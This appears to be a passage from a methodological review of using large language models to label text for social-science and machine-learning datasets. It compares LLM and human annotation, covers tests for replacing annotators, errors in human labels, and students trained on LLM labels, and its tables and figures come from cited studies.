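A real application used 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study had asked which states present climate change as a security issue. The researchers judged 24 of 200 randomly sampled passages ambiguous, often because a speaker called climate change a threat to survival without mentioning security institutions. Choosing different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between groups of states.

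The simple form of the bounds assumes that every text not marked ambiguous is labeled correctly. When all the LLMs make the same mistake, their labels agree, and only the random sample can reveal the error.

### What equal agreement leaves open

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these results that quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders. The agreement figures don't support a conclusion this strong.

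The benchmark is a problem because the three students were the paper's authors and knew its hypotheses. They also worked without training, a pilot round or a discussion of difficult cases, all of which are standard in professional coding. They skipped these steps on purpose, so that people would have no information that the LLMs lacked, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The LLMs therefore matched people who were applying an unfamiliar codebook without preparation. The students' labels do seem reasonable, since in three studies with original human labels, the students disagreed with those labels no more than with each other.

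The more serious problem is that equal agreement can hide different kinds of mistakes, as it did with the two annotators of toxic comments. If three people each mislabel ten of 100 texts at random and an LLM mislabels the ten sarcastic ones, the LLM will agree with each person about as often as the people agree with each other.

Using 13 models helps only if their mistakes differ. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that three of their four LLMs, each from a different company, labelled Reddit comments "disapproval" and "annoyance" more often than people did, and "neutral" less often. A vote among those three would keep the bias, and their agreement would make a comment labelled this way look like a clear case.

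Counting the texts on which nearly all LLMs agree with each other but contradict all three people would test for shared bias more directly than averaging alpha.

### Whether LLMs apply the definition or the ordinary meaning

LLMs from different companies may share biases partly because they learn the ordinary meaning of a category's name from similar text, but researchers often need a narrower meaning. For example, one dataset of US protests includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while another widely used coding scheme excludes them. An LLM that relies on its general idea of a protest will label these rallies the same way under both codebooks and be wrong under one of them.

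*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) tested LLMs, mainly Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three real codebooks covering US protests, political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos. The best F1 scores, averaged over categories in proportion to their size, were 0.65 for protests, 0.57 for violence and 0.21 for manifestos, where the models had to choose among 142 categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 0.51 for protests.

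Low scores could mean that the texts are hard, so Halterman and Keith also altered the Pakistan codebook to test whether the models followed its definitions. In one test, they shuffled the category names, so that the definition of a riot, for example, might appear under another category's name. A model that followed the definitions would be unaffected, but both models did worse. Both also did worse when Halterman and Keith replaced the names with uninformative ones.

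In another test, Halterman and Keith added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tested the models with both changes, with each one alone, and with neither. A model should drop the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present, but both models performed poorly across the four combinations. Most removals of parts of the codebook from Mistral 7B's prompt lowered its score, but it scored higher with only the category names than with the names and their definitions.

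These are small models from 2024, and newer ones do much better on the same material. When Nakamura and colleagues used Halterman and Keith's version of the Pakistan codebook, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original human labels, compared with 0.46 for the three students. The newer models reproduce the original coding well, but not necessarily by following the definitions. If the codebook's definition of a riot agrees with the ordinary one on most news reports, a model that uses only the category name will also score well. Repeating the shuffled-name test on the newer models would distinguish the two explanations.

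More recently, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine LLMs on five datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition of toxicity or hate. They first asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models labelled more accurately when the two were close. Improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models had made with a basic prompt, and the mistakes about which a model was most confident rarely changed.

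The same models did respond to definitions, labeling fewer comments toxic when given a narrower definition and more when given a broader one. This happened even when the researchers had deliberately supplied the wrong definition for the dataset. The models' confidence stayed about the same in all conditions, so it couldn't be used to detect a wrong definition. A definition can evidently shift how often a model uses a label without changing the model's underlying assessment of particular comments.

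Some of the 65% that remained uncorrected may not be errors. Casanova and colleagues counted any mismatch with the dataset's label as a mistake, but toxicity datasets contain ambiguous comments and some wrong human labels, and no prompt should be expected to fix the resulting mismatches. However, ambiguity doesn't readily explain why the shuffled names lowered scores in Halterman and Keith's test, since the texts and definitions didn't change.

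Labelled examples may teach a model a category that a definition fails to convey. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 21,000 human-labelled reports from Pakistan, and its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. For manifestos, F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.38. Most of the learning on these tasks came from the first tenth of the examples, so a project might need far fewer human labels than the full training set.

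### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether a specific LLM can replace human annotators on a specific task. It requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose three people and an LLM have labelled the same 100 letters. The test compares how closely one person, A, and the LLM each agree with the other two people. For each letter, A's score is the share of those two people who gave the same label as A, and the LLM's score is the share who gave the same label as the LLM. Whichever has the higher score gets credit for the letter, and both get credit if they tie.

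Say that A and the LLM tie on 80 letters, the LLM is closer on 8 and A is closer on 12. The LLM is then at least as good as A on 88% of the letters, and A is at least as good as the LLM on 92%. Calderon and colleagues call these the advantage probabilities. On this count A is slightly better, but A is also slower and more expensive. The test therefore subtracts a cost allowance, ε, from A's figure, and the LLM wins against A if

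LLM's advantage probability > A's advantage probability − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The size of ε depends on who the annotators are. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which applied the test to three graduate students, used 0.15, the value for skilled annotators. Here that lowers A's figure to 77%, and the LLM's 88% is significantly higher (t = −2.46, p ≈ 0.008). With no allowance, the LLM would not have won.

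The procedure then repeats the comparison with each of the other two people left out. Running several tests makes a chance win more likely, so the procedure applies a correction that limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. The LLM passes if its winning rate, the share of people it wins against, is at least 0.5. With three people, it has to win against at least two.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, each with 3 to 13 annotators. On nine of the ten, at least one LLM passed their test with at least one prompt. Commercial models such as GPT-4o did better than the open models of the time, and including examples in the prompt generally helped.

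Requiring "at least one" combination to pass is a lenient standard when there are up to 24 to choose from. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, some combination of LLM and prompt passed the test on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations tested passed. A researcher who picks one LLM and one prompt without testing them should expect a pass rate closer to 42%.

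The cost allowance can also let an LLM pass the test while missing every case of a rare category. Suppose all three people find the same 9 threats among 100 letters, while an LLM labels every letter "no threat". The LLM ties with each person on 91 letters and loses on 9. Its advantage probability is 91%, and each person's is 100%, or 85% after an allowance of 0.15. The difference is statistically significant, even after the correction for multiple tests, so the LLM beats all three people and passes. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant for unbalanced categories, which researchers should use when a category is rare.

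*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from members of the same group, avoids the problem by using alpha. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's and compares alpha before and after. The LLM passes if the replacement raises disagreement, measured as 1 − α, by no more than 10%. When people agree perfectly, as they do about the nine threats, the test allows no increase and the LLM fails. The test also works when different people labelled different items, as is usual in crowdsourcing.

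With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 95. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one dataset of restaurant reviews and none passing on one about loneliness, where alpha among people was 0.90. One image dataset had independently established correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

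Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha among people is below 0.2, because there is little shared judgement for an LLM to preserve. This rule would exclude the emotive-rhetoric task, which has an alpha of −0.02. They also name two limits that apply at any threshold. A test based on human labels cannot detect a bias that people and the LLM share, and an LLM can pass by agreeing with the larger group of annotators while consistently contradicting a smaller one.

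### Matching the majority and missing the spread

Some tasks depend on knowing the minority view. If 60% of people consider a joke offensive and 40% do not, a moderator may want to know that people disagree. An LLM that answers "offensive" matches the majority, but its label doesn't show the disagreement.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can predict how people split when labeling hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared asking the model what percentage of people would say yes with asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. Asking for a percentage predicted human disagreement better in 95% of 120 paired comparisons, but predicted the majority label better in only 28%. A method chosen for predicting the majority label can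 therefore be the wrong one for finding items people disagree on.

Training a model to reason can make it worse at estimating how people split over a label. Ni and colleagues compared models trained on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On the items that split people most evenly, the reasoning-trained models estimated the split better in only 9 of 50 comparisons. In a small sample of their written reasoning, they usually assumed that everyone would apply the labeling guidelines the same way. The ordinary chat models estimated the split better when asked to reason step by step.

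Small models trained on human labels sometimes predicted disagreement better than any LLM. For hate speech, predictions from DeBERTa, a small text model, had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best LLM. But for preferences between chatbot answers, DeBERTa's correlation was 0.02 and the best LLM's was 0.23. Training such a model also takes thousands of items with several human labels each, which most projects don't have.

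Inoshita and colleagues found a similar gap with 28 emotion categories. They asked four LLMs for 40 answers about each of 2,000 Reddit comments and compared the spread of the answers with the spread of human labels. The correlation between an LLM's uncertainty about a comment and how much people disagreed was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small RoBERTa model trained on human labels. LLMs did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval and realization.

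These weak correlations seem to conflict with the finding that LLMs disagree on the same political texts as people. The results may differ because Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models, whereas Inoshita and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly. Nakamura and colleagues also ran single models ten times, and the results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of those that did not. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, so its repeated answers were almost no help in identifying contested texts.

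A student model trained on one stable LLM's labels would also lose this information. If the LLM always labels a certain kind of joke offensive, the student learns a probability close to 1 for those jokes, whereas training on individual people's labels would give 0.6.

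## When the human labels are wrong or machine-influenced

Most comparisons between LLMs and people count the LLM as wrong whenever its label differs from the human label. If the person made the mistake, the comparison counts a correct LLM label as an error, and a student model trained on the human label learns the mistake.

### Using LLMs to find mistakes in human labels

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) looked for such mistakes in four datasets about factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply, and the label is "consistent" if the source supports everything in the second text.

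GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, labelled each item using four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged the eight resulting probabilities of "consistent". If the average was 0.98, for example, the ensemble's label was "consistent" with a confidence of 0.98, and they flagged the item as a possible labelling error if its original label was "inconsistent". One flagged item had the original label "inconsistent" even though the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the reply was "She is the nominee in 2016".

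Two of the paper's authors then relabelled the disputed items in a sample of 640, without seeing the original or LLM labels. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.49 when they worked separately, and 0.85 after they discussed their differences. The researchers accepted the original label without checking where the LLMs agreed with it.

| Dataset | Second text | LLMs differ from original label | Original label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
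|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summary | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | chatbot reply | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | factual claim | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

BEGIN has the highest error rate, although its original annotators had an alpha of about 0.7.

The percentages correspond to about 182 disputed items. The experts sided with the LLMs on 84 of them and with the original label on 98. By this count, the original labels were right on 87% of the 640 items and the LLMs on 85%. The LLMs were therefore useful for finding errors but not more accurate overall. Both figures are probably too high, because they treat all 458 undisputed labels as correct. Some of the 84 corrections may involve ambiguous texts, like those that divided the political-science coders, though the experts left very few items unresolved.

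The LLMs' confidence helped distinguish human errors from LLM errors. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the original, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time. At lower confidence, the original label was more often right. A project with a limited budget could therefore send experts only the disagreements in which the LLMs are most confident.

### What the corrections changed

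Nahum and colleagues also tested whether automatic corrections, with no human review, improve a student model. In training data from the same four datasets, they either removed every item whose label the ensemble contradicted with enough confidence or reversed its label. They then trained two versions of DeBERTa and tested them on the expert-corrected sample. With a high confidence threshold, both methods improved AUC, by up to 4%, and reversing labels worked better than removing items. Making the same changes to randomly chosen items did not help.

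The threshold matters because most disputed labels were correct. If the rates in the test sample also hold for the training data, reversing every disputed label would introduce 98 errors for every 84 it fixed.

Correcting the test labels had a larger effect on the LLMs' measured performance. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, and its accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The DeBERTa student trained on the original labels fell from 0.84 to 0.80 in AUC and from second to eighth place among nine models.

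Correcting the test labels lowered the student's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.73, which implies that it gave the wrong original label on about 60% of the corrected items. If the human errors had been random, the student could not have predicted them, and its score should have risen too. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to label items "inconsistent" too often. Of the corrected items, 58% were consistent, but the student labeled only 36% that way. Some of these items may have been hard for both people and the student.

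The size of the LLMs' improvement is less certain than its direction. Experts checked only items on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, so every correction moved the test labels towards the ensemble's answer. Mistakes that the LLMs shared with the original annotators stayed in the test set and were scored as correct. If 5% of the 458 undisputed labels were wrong, the ensemble's accuracy would be 81% instead of 85%. Having experts review a random sample of undisputed items would have shown how much these shared mistakes raised the measured accuracy.

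Wrong labels are still common in tests of newer models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. For each item, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the official label. In one, the strongest models almost always match the label, and in the other they almost never do. If the second curve fits better, the label is suspect. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% had a wrong label. Some mistakes had been copied from older datasets into newer ones.

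The reference labels for that 95% came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake shared by strong models would again go unnoticed. The method also identified an odd result for Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores answers to guide the training of other models. It matched the official label on 78% of the preference items with detected errors, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. In either case, its high benchmark score would come partly from reproducing the benchmarks' mistakes.

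### Testing a student on its own teacher's labels

The same problem affects comparisons between student models trained on LLM labels and those trained on human labels. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used 2,530 messages from people seeking advice from therapists. The task was to identify cognitive distortions, patterns of biased thinking such as treating one setback as proof of permanent failure. Two of the original annotators both labelled about a third of the messages, and agreed on only 33.7% of those.

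GPT-4 labelled every message five times, and the researchers kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. They trained MentalRoBERTa, a small model for text about mental health, on either GPT-4's labels or the original human labels. The model trained on GPT-4's labels identified the main distortion with an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.38 for the model trained on human labels.

However, the researchers tested each student on the kind of label it had learned from. The 0.56 measures how well the first student predicts GPT-4's labels on new messages, and the 0.38 measures how well the second predicts the original annotators' labels, so comparing the scores doesn't show which student is better at finding distortions.

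A test on labels from the student's own teacher is circular, because the student scores higher by copying the teacher's errors. In the constructed example, only the 200 threats among the 1,000 comments are toxic. Suppose an LLM also labels all 160 profanity-only comments toxic but makes no other mistakes, while people mislabel 10% of comments at random. With enough training labels, a student trained on the LLM's labels learns to label profanity toxic, while one trained on the human labels learns the correct rule despite the random mistakes.

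| Student | Accuracy on LLM labels | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on LLM labels | 100% | 77% | 84% |
| Trained on human labels | 84% | 90% | 100% |

If each student is tested on the kind of label it was trained on, the LLM's student scores 100% and the human-trained student 90%, even though the LLM's student has learned the wrong rule. Testing both on the human labels would rank them correctly, because random errors in a test set lower scores without favouring either student. But human errors are not always random, as the drop in DeBERTa's score on the corrected labels suggests, so human test labels can favour the student trained on human labels.

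Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their F1 scores are not directly comparable. They recalculated the scores relative to chance, which gave 0.44 for GPT-4's student and 0.26 for the other. This adjusts for differences in how common each category is, but the students were still scored against different test labels, so the circularity remains.

### Consistency and correctness

The experiment does show that GPT-4's labels were easier to predict, probably because they were more consistent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.78 across GPT-4's five runs. But all five sets of labels came from the same model, so this figure measures how consistently GPT-4 labels the same items, not whether its labels are correct.

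Sharma and colleagues argue that consistency has to come first, since nobody can assess the correctness of labels that keep changing. They also tried to measure correctness by having three psychology experts, one of them an author of the paper, review 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed. The experts didn't know which source each label came from, and each split their choices almost evenly between the two. Agreement among the experts was low (kappa 0.20), and one rejected both labels 45% of the time. Many of the messages described events or feelings without saying what the writer thought about them, so they may not have contained enough information to identify a distortion.

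Agreement between different LLMs is somewhat better evidence that labels are correct than agreement between runs of one LLM. In *Maya a1* (2026), models from the Qwen family wrote and filtered all the test labels for a small classifier. Gemma, a model from a different family, then labelled the same items without access to Qwen's answers and agreed on 94% to 99% of them. The labels are therefore not specific to Qwen, but LLMs from different companies can still share a bias, as three of them did when labelling emotions on Reddit.

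Having people label the test set is a simple way to avoid circular testing. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a mathematics problem correctly. GPT-4o mini labelled the training answers as right or wrong. For the first of the two language models studied, master's students labelled the test answers, and they agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of them, depending on the dataset. A classifier that copied GPT-4o mini perfectly would score 100% against GPT-4o mini's labels but only 91% to 95% against the students' labels. For the second language model, GPT-4o mini also labelled the test answers, and the paper advises caution about those results.

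### When people see the LLM's suggestions first

Human test labels only solve this problem if people make them independently. Many projects instead show people an LLM's labels and ask them to fix any mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of showing people LLM labels in a preregistered experiment with 350 crowdworkers and 7,000 annotations.

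The study's main dataset consisted of 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, and more than one could apply to a quote. Five workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

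Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds without them. They may have spent the extra time rating the suggestions, which workers in the other group didn't have to do. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

Workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by an average of 40% without its suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. The number of quotes labeled as coming from people who based their vaccination decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. This motive would look rare to a researcher using the first set of labels but would rank among the more common motives in the second.

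GPT-4's measured performance also rose. Schroeder and colleagues measured its average F1 across the 20 labels at 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions instead of GPT-4's.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since a worker choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and agreement among unassisted workers was only low to moderate. But the rise in F1 can't show this, because GPT-4 influenced the labels used to grade it. Agreement among the assisted workers can't show it either, since all five saw the same suggestions. When GPT-4's answers were already highlighted, the overlap between its labels and those chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to 38%.

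People also accept wrong suggestions on tasks with a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. This suggests that reviewers should be able to reject a label as easily as accept it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

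Sometimes LLMs influence supposedly human labels without the researcher's knowledge. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Mercor, a company that employs some of these contractors, said that it prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches. The report doesn't estimate how many labels were affected.

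## Small text classifiers trained on LLM labels

A fair way to compare LLM labels with human ones is to train one classifier on each, then score both on human-labelled texts that were in neither training set, which avoids circular testing. Pangakis and Wolken made this comparison on 14 yes/no tasks from five social-science studies. The tasks included deciding whether a speech in the US Congress discussed immigration and whether a tweet criticised a research paper. All the data came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have included the human labels.

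For each task, one study trained three small classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on 1,000 human labels and, separately, on 1,000 GPT-4 labels. The median F1 gap between the human-label and GPT-4-label versions was 0.039, and the study concludes that the two kinds of label perform comparably.

### What the median gap hides

The table gives each model's median scores across the 14 tasks.

| Model | Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
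|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT | GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | human | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | human | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 itself | none | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

A gap of 0.039 in F1 is about right for BERT, but DistilBERT lost 0.10 and RoBERTa 0.13. BERT's F1 changed little because its precision fell by 0.21 while its recall rose by 0.20, so it missed fewer texts but wrongly flagged more. A researcher who plans to check every flagged text by hand might therefore prefer the model trained on GPT-4's labels, but it would give a much worse estimate of how common a category is.

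The gap also varied a lot between tasks. BERT did at least as well with GPT-4's labels as with human labels on six of the 14, but its F1 fell by 0.12 to 0.28 on four others.

RoBERTa's low scores partly reflect failed training. With GPT-4's labels, it found no manifesto sentences about the past, although BERT and DistilBERT both reached an F1 of 0.79 on that task with the same labels. With human labels, it found no references to race and no neutral speeches about immigration. Pangakis and Wolken report one score per student model and task, so it is hard to separate the effect of the labels from that of an unlucky training run.

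### How a student learns to over-assign a category

Recall divided by precision is the number of texts an annotator flags for every text that people flag, so an annotator with higher recall than precision uses the category more often than people do. GPT-4 did this on 10 of the 14 tasks. The BERT students trained on GPT-4's labels erred in the same direction as GPT-4 on 12 of the 14 tasks, whereas those trained on human labels overused the category on only four.

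While revising their prompts, Pangakis and Wolken noticed that GPT-4's most common mistake was to flag texts whose language was only loosely associated with the category. In the immigration task, GPT-4 at first flagged any speech that mentioned a foreign country or a foreigner. They reworded the prompt to rule this out, but such revisions usually improved F1 only slightly. GPT-4's final labels for this task still had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90.

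Labels like these repeatedly pair the names of foreign countries with "immigration", so training raises the student's weight on those names, just as it raised the weight on profanity in the constructed example.

The student model can flag too many texts to an even greater degree than the LLM that labeled its training data. One task was to find references to political groups in headlines and social media posts. Judging by the published scores, people found nearly 60 such references in the 1,000 test texts. GPT-4 flagged roughly 150 texts, and the BERT student trained on its labels flagged roughly 220. The BERT student trained on human labels flagged about 45.

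A cut-off at 0.5 can produce this pattern. Suppose that 100 training headlines name a politician, and that people label 30 of them as references to a political group while an LLM labels 60. A student that recognises politicians' names but can't tell which of these headlines refer to a group will give each one a probability of 0.3 if trained on the human labels and 0.6 if trained on the LLM's. With a cut-off of 0.5, the student trained on human labels flags none of the headlines, fewer than people did, and the one trained on LLM labels flags all 100, more than the LLM did. BERT can make finer distinctions than this, but 1,000 labels may not be enough for it to learn them.

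Raising the cut-off would recover some of the lost precision. When Pangakis and Wolken pooled all the tasks and varied the cut-off, the trade-off between precision and recall was only slightly worse with GPT-4's labels. However, pooling gives more weight to common categories, on which GPT-4 did well. In the example with the politicians, a higher cut-off can't separate the 30 headlines from the 70, because all 100 have the same score.

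Some of GPT-4's apparent false positives may be references that human annotators missed. Pangakis and Wolken accept this, but argue that human errors would lower every model's score equally. That holds only if the errors are random, because consistent errors favour the student model trained on human labels.

### The same labels, five training runs

Lu and Smith trained each RoBERTa student five times, so their results show how much the outcome varies between runs. They used four public datasets: film reviews, product listings (Ecommerce), sentences from party manifestos (Manifestos), and tweets that are hateful, offensive or neither (Toxic). The LLM annotators were two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. To measure stability, Lu and Smith treated the five trained students as five annotators and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between their predictions.

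| Training labels | Manifestos: accuracy | Manifestos: macro-F1 | Manifestos: alpha | Ecommerce: accuracy | Ecommerce: macro-F1 | Ecommerce: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.6% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 96.3% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.0% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 66.1% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.5% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 92.7% | 0.93 | 0.79 |

On film reviews, the source of the labels made almost no difference. On the manifestos, where the task was to classify sentences as about the past, present or future, labels from the 3B model lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points and macro-F1 by 37. The larger fall in macro-F1 suggests that the students failed mainly on the less common categories. Lu and Smith read the errors and confirmed that both the LLMs and the students trained on their labels did worst on rare categories. On the Toxic dataset, in which most tweets are offensive but not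 hateful, the 7B model's labels similarly lowered accuracy from 91% to 84% and macro-F1 from 0.75 to 0.57.

The instability may matter more to a researcher who trains a student only once. All five runs gave the same prediction for 82% of the manifesto sentences when trained on human labels, but for only 30% when trained on the 7B model's labels. The 7B model's labels produced more accurate students than the 3B model's, but less consistent ones.

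A likely reason is that inconsistent labels leave more texts near the cut-off. If an LLM labels similar sentences "past" about as often as "present", the student learns probabilities close to 0.5 for both, and a small difference between runs can change the prediction. Some published figures look odd, though. The accuracy of the students trained on the 3B model's manifesto labels reportedly did not vary at all between runs, although half of individual predictions changed.

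Students trained on LLM labels also stopped improving at smaller training set sizes, as the error decomposition predicts. Lu and Smith used at most 5,000 training texts per dataset, so for larger sets they relied on a graph from an earlier study.

Both LLMs were very weak annotators. They date from 2024, and each had to answer with a single token after seeing three randomly chosen examples, so it could not reason about the text first. Pangakis and Wolken also used the manifesto data, and their results give a rough idea of what a better annotator would have changed. Averaged over past, present and future, their BERT students had an F1 of 0.78 when trained on human labels and 0.75 when trained on GPT-4's. Lu and Smith's corresponding figures are 0.79 with human labels and 0.61 with the 7B model's. The two studies set up the task differently, but most of the gap Lu and Smith found on the manifestos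 probably came from using a small LLM.

### Filtering or replacing doubtful labels

Inconsistent labels can reveal an LLM's lapses on hard texts, but not the errors it makes every time. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text three times, with some randomness in its answers. About 85% of texts received the same label every time, and these labels were considerably more accurate than the rest. Yet dropping the inconsistent labels from BERT's training data lowered its average F1 by 0.004. The filter removed only a small share of the labels and kept every mistake that GPT-4 made all three times, which is the kind a student model learns most easily.

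Lu and Smith tested two remedies on the 7B model's labels. The first measures the LLM's uncertainty about a text by its entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the probability the LLM gives to each category and the sum runs over all categories. With three categories, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while an even split gives 1.10. The second remedy, which they call a consistency ensemble, has the LLM label each text several times with different examples in the prompt and looks for labels that change.

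Both remedies then replace the doubtful LLM labels with human ones. They are ways of choosing which texts people should label, so neither would help a project that has no human labels for training.

Replacing the highest-entropy labels had little effect. Accuracy on the three harder datasets was slightly lower than with no remedy, but the differences were roughly within the variation between runs. A small LLM can be confidently wrong, and entropy doesn't identify those errors.

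The ensemble worked much better. On the manifestos, it raised macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.78 and alpha from 0.44 to 0.83, both nearly as high as with human labels. On the product listings, alpha rose from 0.79 to 0.94. On the Toxic dataset, the ensemble raised macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.74, but alpha fell from 0.68 to 0.61. Only the Toxic results support Lu and Smith's claim in their introduction that neither remedy stabilises training.

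Lu and Smith don't report how many labels the ensemble replaced. A 7B model may change its answer often when the examples change, so people may have supplied a large share of the training labels. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen labels with human ones would have shown how much of the improvement came from finding the right texts rather than from having more human labels.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied LLM labels for items in a network, such as linked web pages. Even within one category, the LLM's reliability varied sharply between clusters of similar items. The paper's method estimates reliability for each cluster without human labels, then uses those estimates to select which labels to trust and which to correct. It outperformed earlier methods that also used no human labels, with the largest gains on data where the clusters differed most.

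### Whether stronger annotators have closed the gap

Two studies from 2026 repeat the comparison with better LLMs and several training runs. They reach different conclusions, perhaps largely because their human labels differ in quality.

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained four student models to recognise tweets about specific security threats. Two experts labelled 2,000 tweets with a kappa of 0.89, and the researchers kept only the tweets the experts agreed on. The LLM annotator was Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows average F1 over five runs on 400 human-labelled tweets.

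| Student | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 LLM labels | 11,451 LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| CySecBERT | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| SecRoBERTa | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.924 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 0.947 | 0.917 | 0.926 |

With equal numbers of labels, every student scored about 3 percentage points higher when trained on human labels than on LLM labels. Using 7.6 times as many LLM labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The remaining gap came mostly from lower precision, as it had with GPT-4, while recall stayed within two points. F1 varied little between runs with either kind of label, so the severe instability that Lu and Smith found did not recur. However, Kurniawan and colleagues did not check whether individual predictions changed between runs.

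They also trained students on all the human and LLM labels together. For three of the four students, F1 was lower than with human labels alone, though one of the differences was tiny. LLM labels outnumbered human ones by almost eight to one, so the students would have learned mainly to reproduce Llama's relevance labels for tweets. A project that already has good human labels may therefore gain nothing by adding many more from an LLM.

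Hakimi and colleagues found a smaller, and sometimes reversed, gap on their dataset of TikTok comments about immigration. They trained four student models ten times each on labels from crowdworkers, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model. The scores are average macro-F1 against human majority labels.

| Student | 3,800 human | 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 24,774 Qwen3.5 |
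|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
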